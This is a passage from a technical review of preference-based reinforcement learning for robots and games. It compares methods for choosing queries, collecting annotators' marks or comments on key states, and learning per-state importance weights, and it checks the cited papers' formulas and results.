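Choosing queries clearly helped the ensemble, but it did not significantly help the subspace method. With chosen queries, the subspace method scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble, so even with random queries it must have been about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with chosen queries. In this experiment, how the reward model was fitted mattered more than how the queries were chosen. When Zhou and Biyik replaced information gain with disagreement or entropy, choosing queries no longer helped the subspace method at all.

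A script produced these labels by comparing summed rewards and adding noise, so 5 to 15% of them were wrong. Zhou and Biyik also ran all five methods on existing labels from crowdworkers, the only human labels in the study, and none did better with chosen queries than with random ones. They suspect that the crowdworkers had different preferences, which their method cannot represent. The crowdworkers may also not have judged by summed reward, which would make the models' uncertainty estimates less reliable.

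### Why uncertainty does not lead to key states

Disagreement and information gain both score a query using only the predicted returns of its segments. Each return is a sum, so it can be uncertain because of one event or because of many small differences.

For example, suppose two reward models compare segments A and B. The first gives each of A's 50 steps 0.025 more reward than the corresponding step in B, and the second gives each 0.025 less. The differences in return are 1.25 and −1.25, so the models predict that A is preferred with probabilities 0.78 and 0.22. Now suppose both models give A and B equal rewards on every step except one, in which the arm nudges the cup. The first model gives that step 1.25 more than the corresponding step in B, and the second gives it 1.25 less. The predictions are again 0.78 and 0.22, so both rules rank the two queries equally, although only the second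 involves a possible key state.

Two models can also assign different rewards to individual steps but the same total to a segment. One might give a reward of 2 for the grasp and none for the lift, while the other does the opposite. Any segment that contains both steps then has the same return under both models, so their predictions match when it is compared with an uneventful segment. If the segment ends between the grasp and the lift, the same comparison gives predictions of 0.88 and 0.5, so an uncertainty rule would tend to select it.

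Uncertainty can therefore help with credit assignment, but only if the candidate segments separate the events. This is a reason to let candidates start at any step instead of cutting each run into fixed blocks of 50 steps. If the grasp and the lift always fall in the same block, comparing blocks cannot separate their effects on the label.

### Comparing segments from the same stage

Many tasks have stages, such as reaching for a cup, grasping it and carrying it. Luan and colleagues argue that comparing segments from different stages wastes labels. When they labelled 20 random pairs per robot-arm task themselves, they tended to prefer the segment from later in the run. Such a label shows that carrying the cup is further along than reaching for it, but not how to reach well.

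A fixed list of stages would require knowledge of the task, so their method estimates how easily the current policy gets from one state to another. The *temporal distance* from state x to state y is

d(x, y) = log [p(y | y) / p(y | x)]

where p(y | x) is the discounted probability of being in y at some later point after starting from x, counting the start itself. The distance from a state to itself is zero. If starting from x makes y a tenth as likely as starting from y, the distance is 2.3. The selection then works as follows:

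1. A network learns to give high scores to pairs of states from the same run and low scores to pairs from different runs. The distances follow from these scores.
2. For each candidate query, the program averages four distances: between the two starts, between the two ends, and between the start of each segment and the end of the other.
3. It also computes the disagreement among three reward models, and scales both quantities to lie between 0 and 1.
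4. It sends the annotator the queries with the highest value of (2 − stage distance) × (0.1 + disagreement).

With this formula, a pair from the same stage with a disagreement of 0.2 scores 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. A pair from stages as far apart as possible needs a disagreement of 0.5 to reach the same score. The network has to keep learning as the policy changes, and success rates fell when Luan and colleagues updated the network less often.

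Suppose we align the segments in the example with three events, so that both segments of every query start at the same step of their runs. Out of 200 queries, 133 then contain no event, up from 89 under random choice. The other 67 contain the same event in both segments. If half of all attempts succeed, 33 of these compare a success with a failure, up from about 4 under random choice. These comparisons are also cleaner, because the two segments share most of their other steps and the pushes on shared steps cancel. The disagreement term still has to filter out the queries with no event.

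The method did well in the simulated tasks. The table compares its success rates for opening a door, averaged over five training runs, with those of PEBBLE, an earlier preference-based method that here used disagreement alone to choose queries.

| Labels | Stage-aligned selection | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 78% | 29% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 93% |

With 500 labels, the results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 23 and 18 percentage points. A script generated all the labels by comparing summed rewards. In a task where the arm sweeps a block into a hole, the success rate with stage-aligned selection fell from 91% to 49% when 10% of the labels were wrong, though PEBBLE did worse, at 30%.

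These results do not show how much better the method is than random choice. Luan and colleagues compared aligned queries with random ones only in an artificial problem with 100 stages and five actions in each, where aligned queries led to faster learning. With that many stages, the two segments in a random pair almost never come from the same one. They describe opening a window as having only two stages, so if the stages are equally long, about half of random pairs are already aligned.

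Their general proof that unaligned queries take more comparisons also seems to contain a counting error. It treats learning as sorting all actions from all stages into one ranking, and assumes that with n stages only n! of the possible rankings lead to the best policy. But any ranking that orders the actions correctly within each stage leads to the best policy. With two stages of two actions each, 6 of the 24 possible rankings do this, not 2. With the corrected count, the minimum number of comparisons is the same for aligned and unaligned queries. A second argument does not depend on this count. If people always prefer the later stage, comparisons across stages give no information about how to act within a stage, and only about one in n random queries is useful.

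Some human evidence supports the way the method identifies stages. Luan and colleagues looked at 50 queries per task without knowing which method had chosen them, and judged the two segments to be in the same stage more often when their own method had chosen the query. They did not test whether people label such queries more accurately. Experiments with a scripted labeller can't test this either, because all comparisons are equally easy for it.

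### Choosing segments with distinct movements

Ni and colleagues try to make queries easier to judge by looking for segments in which the robot clearly moves, and moves differently. Their program draws random pairs and filters them twice:

1. For each segment, it estimates how densely the positions of the robot's gripper cluster together. A gripper that stays in one place produces a high density. The program keeps the 30% of pairs with the lowest total density.
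2. For each remaining segment, it finds the main direction of movement by principal component analysis, which picks out the line along which the positions vary most. It then keeps the pairs whose directions are least alike, as measured by the dot product of the two direction vectors.

The second filter uses principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the gripper moved but not which way it moved, so the sign of each direction vector is arbitrary. Two identical movements can therefore get a dot product of −1 and count as completely different, unless the program fixes the signs in a step that the formula omits.

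For key states, the first filter is the greater concern. It works well if the decisive events involve large movements. But a gripper often slows down or stops while it closes around an object, so a segment centred on a careful grasp may look like one in which nothing happens. A team that uses this filter should check whether segments with known key events pass it.

Ni and colleagues tested their method on six simulated robot-arm tasks with 250 to 1,000 scripted labels each. Adding it to PEBBLE raised the average success rate from 53% to 86%, and adding it to MRN, another preference-based method, raised it from 54% to 97%. Part of this gain comes from a second component, a bonus for exploring states similar to those in preferred segments. The selection rule still did better than MRN alone without the bonus. It contributed more than the bonus in some tasks, such as locking a door, and less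 in others, such as pressing a handle.

They did not include random choice in the comparison, although they cite earlier work in which uncertainty-based selection beat it on complex tasks. They argue for the method on the grounds that people can compare clearly different movements more easily, but they used scripted labels, so they did not test this. Performance dropped sharply when they made 10% of the labels wrong, which suggests that easier queries would be valuable if they reduced people's errors.

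### Choosing by importance and the bias it creates

All the selection rules so far score whole segments. A reward model can learn importance weights along with the rewards from the labels, and a program could use these weights to look for key states directly. Kim and colleagues proposed this use of their weights as future work.

A simple version would multiply the disagreement about each step's reward by that step's weight and add the results. In the earlier example, the models differed by 0.05 on each of 50 steps in one query and by 2.5 on a single nudge in the other. If the weights within a segment add up to 1, each of the 50 steps has a weight of about 0.02, and the first query scores 50 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.05. If the nudge has a weight of 0.8, the second scores 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. An ordinary uncertainty rule would score the two queries equally, but this version scores the second 40 times as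 high.

Choosing segments by weight is risky because the weights come from the labels collected so far. Suppose the early labels led to high weights for grasping and setting down the cup, but not for clearing the obstacle. If the program then shows only segments with highly weighted steps, the annotator never sees the obstacle again, because it is too far from the other events to share a segment with them. No new label can raise the weight for clearing it, and the policy may learn to knock it over. Ensemble disagreement probably carries less of this risk, since separately trained networks often differ on unfamiliar states, but they can also agree on a wrong value.

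Labels can become too concentrated even without such a rule. Christiano and colleagues noticed that their contractors labeled at uneven rates, which could bunch the labels in narrow parts of the state space. They list this as one possible reason human labels often did somewhat worse than scripted ones in the Atari games.

Choosing some of the queries at random limits the problem. If 20% of 200 queries are random, that makes 40 random queries. The obstacle appears in at least one segment of a random pair 21% of the time, so about 8 of the 40 will show it. If 10% are random, about 4 of the 20 will show it, and the chance that none will is 1%. Random queries should continue throughout training, because a new policy can run into events that did not occur in earlier runs.

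Random queries are not enough for rare events. If the obstacle is present in only one run out of ten, 40 random queries show it less than once on average and miss it 41% of the time. Even 200 would show it only about 4 times. A team worried about rare failures has to find them another way, such as by searching the recordings for unusual forces on the gripper, and add those segments to the queries by hand.

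The random queries are also the only ones that show how well the reward model does on typical behaviour, because the selected ones are unusually difficult or eventful. For the random queries to serve as a test, the team has to record the model's predictions for them before training on their labels. With 40 labels and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a serious failure but too large to compare two good models. About 18 of the 40 random queries will show no key event, which is a modest drawback.

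## Asking annotators to mark the states that decided their choice

Even a well-chosen query yields only one label, which doesn't show which of the query's 100 steps decided it, though the annotator often knows. If an annotator chose segment A because the arm in segment B dropped the cup, they could mark the drop, and the reward model might then not need a second label to rule out the other steps.

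Researchers have tried several ways of collecting this extra information. In some, annotators mark particular steps, and in others they also label those steps as good or bad.

| What the annotator adds | Identifies steps | Says good or bad | Who supplied it in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks on the steps that mattered | Yes | No | A program |
| A typed comment, which software turns into highlights | Indirectly | Yes | People, and a program in separate tests |
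| Reason tags for the preferred clip | No | For the whole clip | People |
| Key moments in a single clip | Yes | No | Not stated in the main text |
| Progress, setback or standstill for each interval | Yes | Yes | People at first, then a trained model |

### Marking steps

In *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024), the annotator chooses a segment and then marks the steps in both segments that mattered for the choice. Karalus decided against also having annotators mark single sensor readings because people find robot states hard to read and the number of options would add to their mental load.

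Training compares the marks with a measure of how sensitive the reward model is to each step. Let x_t be the list of numbers that describe the state and action at step t. The *saliency* of the step is

ξ_t = Σ_k | average of ∂r_t/∂x_t,k |

The derivative measures how much the predicted reward would change if the k-th number changed slightly. The average covers 16 copies of the step with a little random noise added, which makes the result more stable. The full loss, with a misprinted bracket corrected, is

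L = L_pref + 0.25 L_mark + 0.23 L_sparse

L_mark = −Σ_t [m_t log σ(ξ_t) + (1 − m_t) log(1 − σ(ξ_t))]

L_sparse = Σ_t ξ_t

L_pref is the usual loss for the comparison, m_t is 1 for a marked step and 0 otherwise, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The program averages L_mark and L_sparse over the segments. L_mark favours high saliency at marked steps and low saliency elsewhere. L_sparse lowers saliency everywhere, on the assumption that people's explanations mention only a few steps.

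A mark therefore makes the predicted reward more sensitive to what happens at that step, but the preference label determines whether the reward goes up or down. If the annotator marks the drop in segment B and prefers segment A, the reward model learns that the drop was bad.

With the reported weights, the sparsity loss seems to outweigh the marks. Saliency is never negative, so σ(ξ_t) is at least 0.5, and L_mark pushes the saliency of a marked step up by at most 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, while L_sparse pushes it down by 0.23. If the code sums both terms as the formulas do, the net downward push on saliency near zero is 0.105 at marked steps and 0.355 at unmarked ones, so marking a step only slows the decline in its saliency.

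Karalus tested the method on three simulated walking and running tasks with 700 comparisons each. No people took part. A script produced the labels by comparing true rewards, and the marks came from integrated gradients, a technique that estimates how much each input contributed to a network's output. Karalus applied it to an already trained policy, so the marks probably show which steps mattered for choosing actions rather than which decided the comparison.

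With error-free labels, the marks gave better average results than PEBBLE in all three tasks, but the confidence intervals overlapped in two. Only the one-legged Hopper clearly learned faster, and both methods reached the same reward in the end. Karalus also simulated five kinds of human error, and the marks sped up learning significantly in several of these tests.

### Turning comments into highlights

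Holk, Marta and Leite (2024), in *PREDILECT*, let people explain their choices in their own words. After choosing a clip, a person can type a reason, and software processes it:

1. GPT-4, a large language model, receives the comment and a list of features, such as speed, distance to the goal and distance to people. For each feature that the comment mentions, it reports whether the robot behaved well and whether the value was high or low.
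2. A program computes this feature at every step of the preferred segment and finds the stretch of a fixed length where it is highest or lowest.
3. This stretch becomes a positive or negative *highlight*.

For a highlight h that ends at step e, let

S(h) = r_e + λ r_(e−1) + λ² r_(e−2) + …

where λ gives earlier steps less weight. The full loss is

L = L_pref − a × (average S over positive highlights) + b × (average S over negative highlights)

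with positive weights a and b. These signs follow the stated aim of raising the reward for positive highlights and lowering it for negative ones. The printed formulas have the opposite signs, which would achieve this only with negative weights.

A negative highlight can correct a mistake that importance weights can't. When the preferred arm grasps the cup and later drops it, the comparison also raises the reward for the drop, at first with a push of 0.5. If the annotator marks the drop as bad and b is 0.7, the total push on the drop is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2.

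But unlike the push from a comparison, the push from a highlight doesn't weaken as the reward model learns, so something else, such as a limit on the model's output, has to stop these rewards from growing.

The software also has to infer which moment the person meant. One participant wrote that the robot did not hit a human. GPT-4 translated this into a large distance from people, so the program would highlight the stretch where the robot was farthest from anyone, even though nothing may have happened there. The method also highlights only the preferred segment, so it can't highlight the drop in segment B when the annotator chooses A.

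Holk and colleagues tested the method with people on a simulated robot that has to reach a star while moving among three pedestrians. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk and kept 40 of them, 20 who could add comments and 20 who only compared clips. Each group gave 400 answers. The policy trained with comments reached a reward just above 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the one trained without them. Participants who could comment did so on 61% of their choices. Measured against a person's reading of the same comments, GPT-4 was 86% accurate at identifying features, 77% at identifying whether the robot had behaved well, and 80% at identifying high or low values. It listed features that nobody had mentioned 11.5% of the time.

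In two simulated control tasks, a scripted labeller supplied both the comparisons and the highlights. 200 comparisons with highlights led to better results than 400 without. The script based its highlights on the forward speed of a running robot and on the distance between a robot arm and its target. The true rewards depend largely on the same quantities, so the highlights revealed much of what the model had to learn. Even so, highlights could not replace comparisons. In the running task, the final reward was 2,378 with both kinds of feedback from 200 queries, but only 635 with highlights alone.

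### Tags for a whole clip

Choosing reasons from a list takes less effort than typing them. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected human answers to 350 queries about a simulated off-road vehicle avoiding obstacles. Annotators also tagged the preferred clip with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The loss is

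L = L_pref + 0.2 L_reason + 0.001 L_reg

L_reason is the cross-entropy between the annotator's tags and the network's predicted tags. The network predicts the reward and the tags from the same early layers, so learning to predict tags also affects the predicted reward. But it predicts the tags from an average over all steps of the clip, so a "safe clearance" tag doesn't show which obstacle the vehicle kept its distance from.

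L_reg penalises large rewards and jumps in reward between neighbouring steps, so it discourages concentrating reward on a few key states. For a 50-step clip, L_reg is 6.1 if one step has a reward of −10 and the rest have 0, but 0.04 if the same total is spread evenly. The effect is small with a weight of 0.001, but a team that expects key states should be careful about increasing the weight.

The policies then trained on the task's own reward plus the learned reward, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2 on the learned part. Three people also compared the resulting runs without knowing which policy produced each one.

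| Reward model trained on | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Chosen by judges, weight 0.1 | Chosen by judges, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Comparisons and tags | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Comparisons and L_reg | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Tags were better than comparisons alone, but L_reg without tags did at least as well as tags without L_reg on all four measures, and L_reg requires no extra time from the annotators. Anyone testing a new kind of feedback should therefore also try simple regularisation on the same comparisons.

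### Marks without a comparison

Annotators can also mark important moments in a single clip. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform for collecting human feedback that includes *keypoint feedback*. The annotator marks a few time steps in a segment, such as those in which the agent picks up a key and opens a door. A separate network learns from these marks to predict such moments in other runs, and the predicted states then guide the agent. The marks do not enter the preference loss. About 100 crowdworkers labelled data for the platform, and the large-scale experiments use their comparisons, but the main text does not specify who placed the marks for the keypoint experiment.

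Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ARM*, ask whether a robot made progress, suffered a setback or stood still between two moments, and code the answers as +1, −1 and 0. The loss is

L = L_interval + L_completion

L_interval is the cross-entropy for these three answers, and L_completion trains a second output to detect when the task is finished. Adding up the predicted answers gives a progress curve over the whole recording. A robot then learns by imitating the recordings, with more weight on actions that led to progress.

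In a test with five annotators, each person labelled 250 samples per eight-hour shift using three-way labels, compared with 100 when they divided recordings into subtasks. Mao and colleagues did not time pairwise comparisons, so the result doesn't show that three-way labels are faster than preference labels. After people had labelled some of the data, a trained model labelled the rest.

On a real two-armed robot that folds towels, replacing subtask labels and their reward model with three-way labels and a new reward model raised the success rate from 78.5% to 92.3%. A new rule for weighting the recorded actions raised it further, to 99.4%.

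Three-way labels can still mark a useful step as a setback. In one recording, the robot adjusts the towel's edge before the final fold, and the model counts this as a setback because the towel briefly looks less folded. But Mao and colleagues describe the adjustment as necessary. If it is part of the best way to finish, its optimal advantage is zero, and the regret model would not penalise it. The labels also don't record how large a setback is, so a small slip and a dropped towel both count as −1.

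### How much a mark can tell

In practice, marking one step out of 50 is worth less than the five or more comparisons that its maximum information content suggests. The mark carries at most log₂ 50 = 5.6 bits, while an answer to a query with two options carries at most 1 bit.

A mark carries 5.6 bits only if every step was equally likely to be marked. If we already expected the annotator to mark the drop with probability 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 was spread evenly over the other 49 steps, the mark carries 1.8 bits on average. Marks are also imprecise. If a mark could equally well refer to any of five neighbouring steps, it carries at most log₂ 50 − log₂ 5 = 3.3 bits. Errors also reduce the information in comparisons. If 10% of the answers are wrong at random, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits.

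Marking a decisive step shows where it is but not how much reward it carries. For example, one reward function might assign −1 to a drop and another −10. The annotator would mark the same step under either function, so we can't use the mark to tell which is right. Yet the difference may determine whether the robot should risk a drop to save time. Comparing a slow, safe run with a fast run that includes a drop would help show which function is right.

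A mark also doesn't show which feature of the step mattered. If the cup falls while it is over the right half of the table, the reward model could still learn to penalize the position instead of the fall. The robot in Tien and colleagues' feeding task learned from a misleading feature of this kind, and marking the right moments would not necessarily have prevented it.

Marks can still reduce the number of comparisons needed to assign credit. A team can't work out the size of the reduction from the number of bits, so it has to measure that directly.

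### Calculating the break-even time

Suppose a plain comparison takes t seconds, and n comparisons with marks produce as good a reward model as N comparisons without them. Marking saves time if the extra work per query takes less than

(N/n − 1) × t

A pilot can estimate these numbers:

1. Divide the annotators into two groups at random and give both the same 200 queries. One group only compares the clips, while the other also marks steps. Record the full time per query, including replays.
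2. Train reward models on 100 of the marked comparisons, and on 50, 100, 150 and 200 of the plain ones. Repeat each training several times with different random subsets.
3. Test all the reward models on the same held-out comparisons and, if possible, by training policies on them. Estimate how many plain comparisons match the 100 marked ones.

Suppose a plain comparison takes 4 seconds, in the range that Christiano and colleagues reported, and 100 marked comparisons do as well as 180 plain ones. The break-even time for marking is then 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 seconds per comparison. If an annotator needs 6 seconds to find and mark the right frame, the 100 marked comparisons take 1,000 seconds and the 180 plain ones take 720, so marking is slower. With longer clips that take 20 seconds to compare, the break-even time would be 16 seconds and marking would save time. If we had assumed that a marked comparison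 is worth 6.6 plain ones because it carries up to 6.6 bits, we would have calculated a break-even time of about 22 seconds for the short clips, seven times too long.

If marks are optional, the break-even time per mark is longer because some queries take no extra time. In the simulated tests by Holk and colleagues, highlights at least halved the number of queries. People commented on 61% of their choices. If their comments also halved the number of queries, the break-even time with 4-second comparisons would be 4 / 0.61 = 6.6 seconds per comment. Few people can think of a reason and type it that fast. If each comparison took 30 seconds, they would have 49 seconds.

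The ratio N/n needs a margin of error. If repeated training runs give values between 1.2 and 2.4, the break-even time for 4-second comparisons could be from 0.8 to 5.6 seconds. The ratio can also change with the number of labels. The advantage that Karalus found disappeared by the end of training, so a pilot with few labels may overestimate the benefit in a larger project.

Marking states takes extra time. Karalus accepts that it also takes more mental effort than giving only a choice, but suggests that people may find it less frustrating. Testing this would require human annotators.

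### Asking only about predicted turning points

A program could save annotators effort by choosing in advance which moments to ask about. In *PREFAB*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2026) tried this with people's emotions rather than an agent's behaviour. Their 25 participants played a two-minute shooting game, then watched a recording and marked how their arousal had risen and fallen. Inspired by the peak-end rule, the researchers trained a model on data from earlier players to predict the turning points in arousal. Participants annotated only the clips around these predicted points, each at least five seconds long, and a program filled the gaps with straight lines.

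Each participant tried three versions: annotating the whole recording, annotating only the predicted clips, and annotating the predicted clips after a preview of each. The version with previews significantly reduced mental and physical workload and increased confidence compared with annotating everything, and sixteen participants liked it best. Without previews, participants often had to react to very short clips with no context. That version offered little benefit, and participants rated its results as less accurate.

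With previews, perceived accuracy did not differ significantly from annotating everything, though a study of 25 people could miss a moderate loss. Moon and colleagues also kept only the parts of the complete annotations around the turning points and filled in the rest with straight lines. The reconstructed curves had an average rank correlation of 0.69 with the originals. This correlation measures how much information the straight lines lose, but not whether people judge a clip the same way out of context.

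The method saved effort rather than time. The predicted clips covered about 68% of the recording on average, so watching them twice could take up to 136% of its length. The clips covered less than half of the recording in only 3 of 50 sessions.

Robot clips may also need a few seconds of context before the moment in question. If annotators can mark only the moments that a program has predicted, they can't report one that it missed. Choosing segments by their importance weights creates the same bias.

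### Invented reasons, late marks and changing standards

People may give a plausible reason that had little to do with their choice, and the way a study asks for reasons can make this more likely. Holk and colleagues asked participants why they preferred the chosen clip and kept only that clip on the screen. Someone who rejected segment B because of the drop would be looking at segment A while thinking of a reason. It is better to show both clips and accept marks in either.

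The masking test described earlier can check these marks. If hiding the marked steps changes no more labels than random masks do, those steps probably did not decide the original choices.

Annotators may also place their marks too late. Moon and colleagues cite earlier findings that people take about 1 to 3 seconds to respond when they annotate a recording of their own experience. In Christiano and colleagues' robotics clips, this delay spans 10 to 120 steps, often more than a whole segment. Annotators should therefore pause the clip and step back to the right frame instead of clicking while it plays.

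People's standards also change over time. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) analysed scores that 50 people gave continuously, from −1 to 1, while watching agents learn three video games. Nearly identical moments at least 100 time steps apart often received very different scores. Ji and Chen think people reward an agent for exploring at first but later expect it to pursue the goal. Slow reactions may also cause some of the variation, because a late score can be attached to a later moment than the one the person was judging.

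Their remedy is to use only comparisons between scores that a person gave at nearly the same time:

1. Take ten consecutive scores, which cover about 5 seconds, and form all 45 possible pairs.
2. In each pair, prefer the moment with the higher score. If the scores differ by less than 5% of the total range, treat the pair as a tie.
3. Train a separate reward model for each person on these preferences.
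4. Let all 50 reward models judge each pair, and average their votes into a label between 0 and 1.

Removing either the short window or the ties made the agents perform worse. For the 15 people with the best results on cognitive tests, individual reward models outperformed a model that predicted the raw scores directly. But for all 50 people, the individual models did slightly worse than the direct method in one game, in which the agent searches for treasure. Voting gave the best results for both groups, and in two games it outperformed a reward designed by experts.

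Clearer instructions can reduce disagreement before any voting. In a test on a simulated driving task, Yuan and colleagues gave annotators five worked examples and discarded labels from people who did poorly on queries that experts had already answered. Agreement with the experts rose to 98%. Part of this gain comes from the filter itself, which removes people who disagree with the experts.

Ji and Chen's approach could be adapted to marks on steps. A team would average the marks of several annotators and use them only to compare steps within the same query, never to compare queries labelled at different times. If seven out of ten annotators mark the drop, m_t for that step is 0.7, and the loss Karalus uses can take this value with no other change.

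## Learning the importance of each state from the labels alone

Marking states takes annotators time, and many existing sets of comparisons contain no marks. A program can instead try to infer from the labels which states decided them. A single label doesn't contain enough information for this, but many labels together may. If annotators reject almost every segment in which the cup falls, whatever else happens in it, a model that puts most of its weight on the fall will predict their labels well. The main difficulty is that the weights and the rewards must be learned from the same comparisons.

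### A weight for each state

Zhang and Kashima compute the return of a segment as follows:

1. An encoder network turns each state s into a list of numbers, f(s).
2. A weighting network reads this list and outputs the state's importance weight, w(s), which can be negative.
3. The program multiplies each list by its weight and adds the results, which gives one list for the whole segment.
4. The return is the inner product of this list with a learned list θ. The program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products.

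In symbols,

R(A) = θ · Σ_t w(s_t) f(s_t)

so the reward of a single state is

r(s) = w(s) × (θ · f(s))

The return is then the plain sum of these rewards, as in the standard model. Splitting the reward into two factors does not by itself change how credit spreads over the steps. The difference comes from two penalties on the weights:

L = L_pref + λ₁ Σ_t |w(s_t)| + λ₂ Σ_t (w(s_t) − w(s_t+1))²

The program sums both penalties over the steps of the two segments and averages them over the queries. The λ₁ penalty pushes every weight towards zero, so only states that help predict the labels keep a sizeable weight. The λ₂ penalty discourages jumps in weight between neighbouring steps, because many important events, such as an enemy ship approaching in a game, last for several steps.

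The jump penalty makes it harder to locate an event precisely. Suppose a total weight of 1 is placed either on one step or evenly across ten neighbouring steps. The λ₁ term is 1 in both cases. The sum of squared jumps is 2 for the single step and only 0.02 for the ten steps, so if both predict the labels equally well, the loss is lower when the weight is spread out.

Zhang and Kashima found in preliminary experiments that almost all weights stayed near zero if they applied the penalties at full strength from the start. This happens because the label's gradient is small at first. For a step in the preferred segment, it pushes the weight by (1 − P) × (θ · f(s)). A new network has small random parameters, so θ · f(s) might be 0.01, and at P = 0.5 the push is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. With λ₁ = 0.01, the penalty pushes the weight towards zero by 0.01, which is more than the label's push. Once θ · f(s)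 has grown to 1, the label's push at the same P is 0.5, and the same penalty removes only weights that hardly affect the predictions. Zhang and Kashima therefore start with small values of λ₁ and λ₂ and raise them linearly during training.

Another weakness of the loss is that training can lower both penalties without concentrating the weights on fewer states, unless something else limits θ, such as a penalty on its size. If every weight halves and θ doubles, all rewards stay the same, but the λ₁ penalty halves and the λ₂ penalty falls to a quarter. A weight is therefore informative only in comparison with other weights. On all 17 datasets in the study, the middle half of the weights lay between −0.1 and 0.1, so a few states stand out only if their weights are much larger than that.

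### Results with scripted labels

The 17 datasets contain recorded behaviour from nine Atari games and four simulated walking robots, with two datasets for each robot. For each dataset, Zhang and Kashima cut 750 segments of 60 steps from 250 runs and formed 5,000 queries. A script used the true rewards to draw three labels per query from the Bradley-Terry model. It counted every step equally, so any key states in these labels come from the task's reward, not from what a person noticed.

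The table shows some of the scores of policies trained on the learned rewards, with standard errors over five repetitions.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 5,374 ± 29 | 5,124 ± 17 |
| Hopper, expert | 3,604 ± 8 | 3,515 ± 38 |
| Boxing | 21.1 ± 13.8 | −9.1 ± 4.5 |
| Enduro | 915 ± 167 | 628 ± 136 |
| Pong | −19.86 ± 0.71 | −19.89 ± 1.03 |
| Seaquest | 108 ± 49 | 156 ± 34 |
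| Ant, medium | 3,111 ± 116 | 3,287 ± 112 |

Zhang and Kashima report that their model beat the equal-weight model on nine datasets. Their figures show it ahead on ten, but they seem to leave one out because a third method scored highest there. The count makes the result look stronger than it is because it includes Pong, where the two models are practically tied. Only the first three differences in the table exceed two standard errors. Their model scored lower on seven datasets, but never by more than two standard errors.

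They suspect that their model does worse when the true reward is dense, meaning the agent receives some reward at nearly every step. Their results don't settle this, because the clearest gain came in HalfCheetah, where the agent also receives a reward at every step.

Of the 60 BeamRider states described earlier, about 75% were judged critical to the game. In another 17%, the ship was flying or firing in open space, and in the remaining 8%, only the screen was flickering. The screen also flickers when a ship explodes, so the network had given weight to a side effect of an important event. In some cases, it also gave a high weight to the frame in which the number of lives drops instead of the earlier frame in which the missile hits. The penalty on jumps may contribute to both errors.

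The 75% figure has no baseline, and many states picked at random might look critical too. Zhang and Kashima check the weights more directly by deleting the highly weighted states from demonstrations and measuring how much worse the results get.

### Weights that depend on the whole segment

In the model above, a state has the same weight wherever it appears. But a dropped cup may decide one query and not another. Kim and colleagues let the weight depend on the rest of the segment. Their network, Preference Transformer, is a *transformer*, a network whose *attention* layers combine information from different positions in a sequence in learned proportions. For a segment of H steps it works like this:

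1. A causal transformer reads the states and actions and produces a vector x_t for each step. "Causal" means that x_t depends only on the steps up to t.
2. A *preference attention layer* computes three things from each x_t: a reward r_t and two vectors, q_t and k_t.
3. For every pair of steps i and t, the layer computes the share of attention that goes from step i to step t: a_it = exp(q_i · k_t) / Σ_j exp(q_i · k_j). The shares from each step i add up to 1.
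4. The importance weight of step t is the average share it receives: w_t = (a_1t + a_2t + … + a_Ht) / H.

The return is w_1 r_1 + … + w_H r_H, where the weights are positive and add up to 1. Step 3 uses the whole segment, so the weight of a stumble can depend on whether the robot recovers afterwards. The reward r_t depends only on the past, so the program can compute it while the robot is still moving.

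Suppose segment A has four steps with rewards 0.1, 0.1, 2.0 and 0.1, and the shares of attention that go to the third step are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8. The third step's weight is their average, 0.85. If the rest of the attention spreads evenly, each of the other steps has a weight of 0.05. Segment B has a reward of 0.1 at every step, so its weighted return is 0.1 whatever its weights are. Then

R(A) = 3 × 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.85 × 2.0 = 1.715

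P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.715 − 0.1))) = 0.83

With equal weights of 1/4, R(A) is 0.575 and P is only 0.62.

### What Preference Transformer achieved

Kim and colleagues gave the preference labels themselves, comparing three-second clips of 100 steps and collecting 100 to 1,000 labels per dataset. They then trained policies on recorded behaviour using the learned rewards. The table shows average scores. The memory model in the table adds up rewards that depend on earlier steps, weighting them equally.

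| Tasks | True reward | Equal weights | Equal weights with memory | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (a four-legged robot finds its way through a maze) | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopper and Walker2d (robots move forward) | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robosuite (an arm lifts a cube or moves a can) | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The advantage is large in the mazes and small for the robot arm, where the equal-weight model had a higher success rate on one of the four datasets (91.0% against 86.8%). Most of the gain for the walking robots comes from one Hopper dataset, where the score rose from 11.6 to 84.5.

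These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the weights. Preference Transformer differs from the equal-weight model in that it weights the steps, its rewards depend on the past, and it uses a different kind of network. In one maze, memory alone raised the score from 31.1 to 62.9, close to Preference Transformer's 70.1. In the other three mazes, memory alone helped little or lowered the score. In AntMaze, Preference Transformer led the equal-weight model by 29 points with human labels and by 24 with scripted labels that count every step equally, so much of the lead probably has nothing to do with how people weight moments. Kim and colleagues suggest that using the past gives the policy a more helpful reward at each step.

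After 300 labels, a simulated Hopper learned to do a double backflip. A policy trained on a reward that depends only on the current state and action did not learn this. Kim and colleagues explain that the reward has to account for the number of rotations, and that number depends on past states.

The weights look plausible in two plotted maze segments. In a successful segment, the weight peaks where the robot turns right towards the goal, while the reward rises gradually as the robot gets closer. In a failed segment, the weight peaks when the robot flips over.

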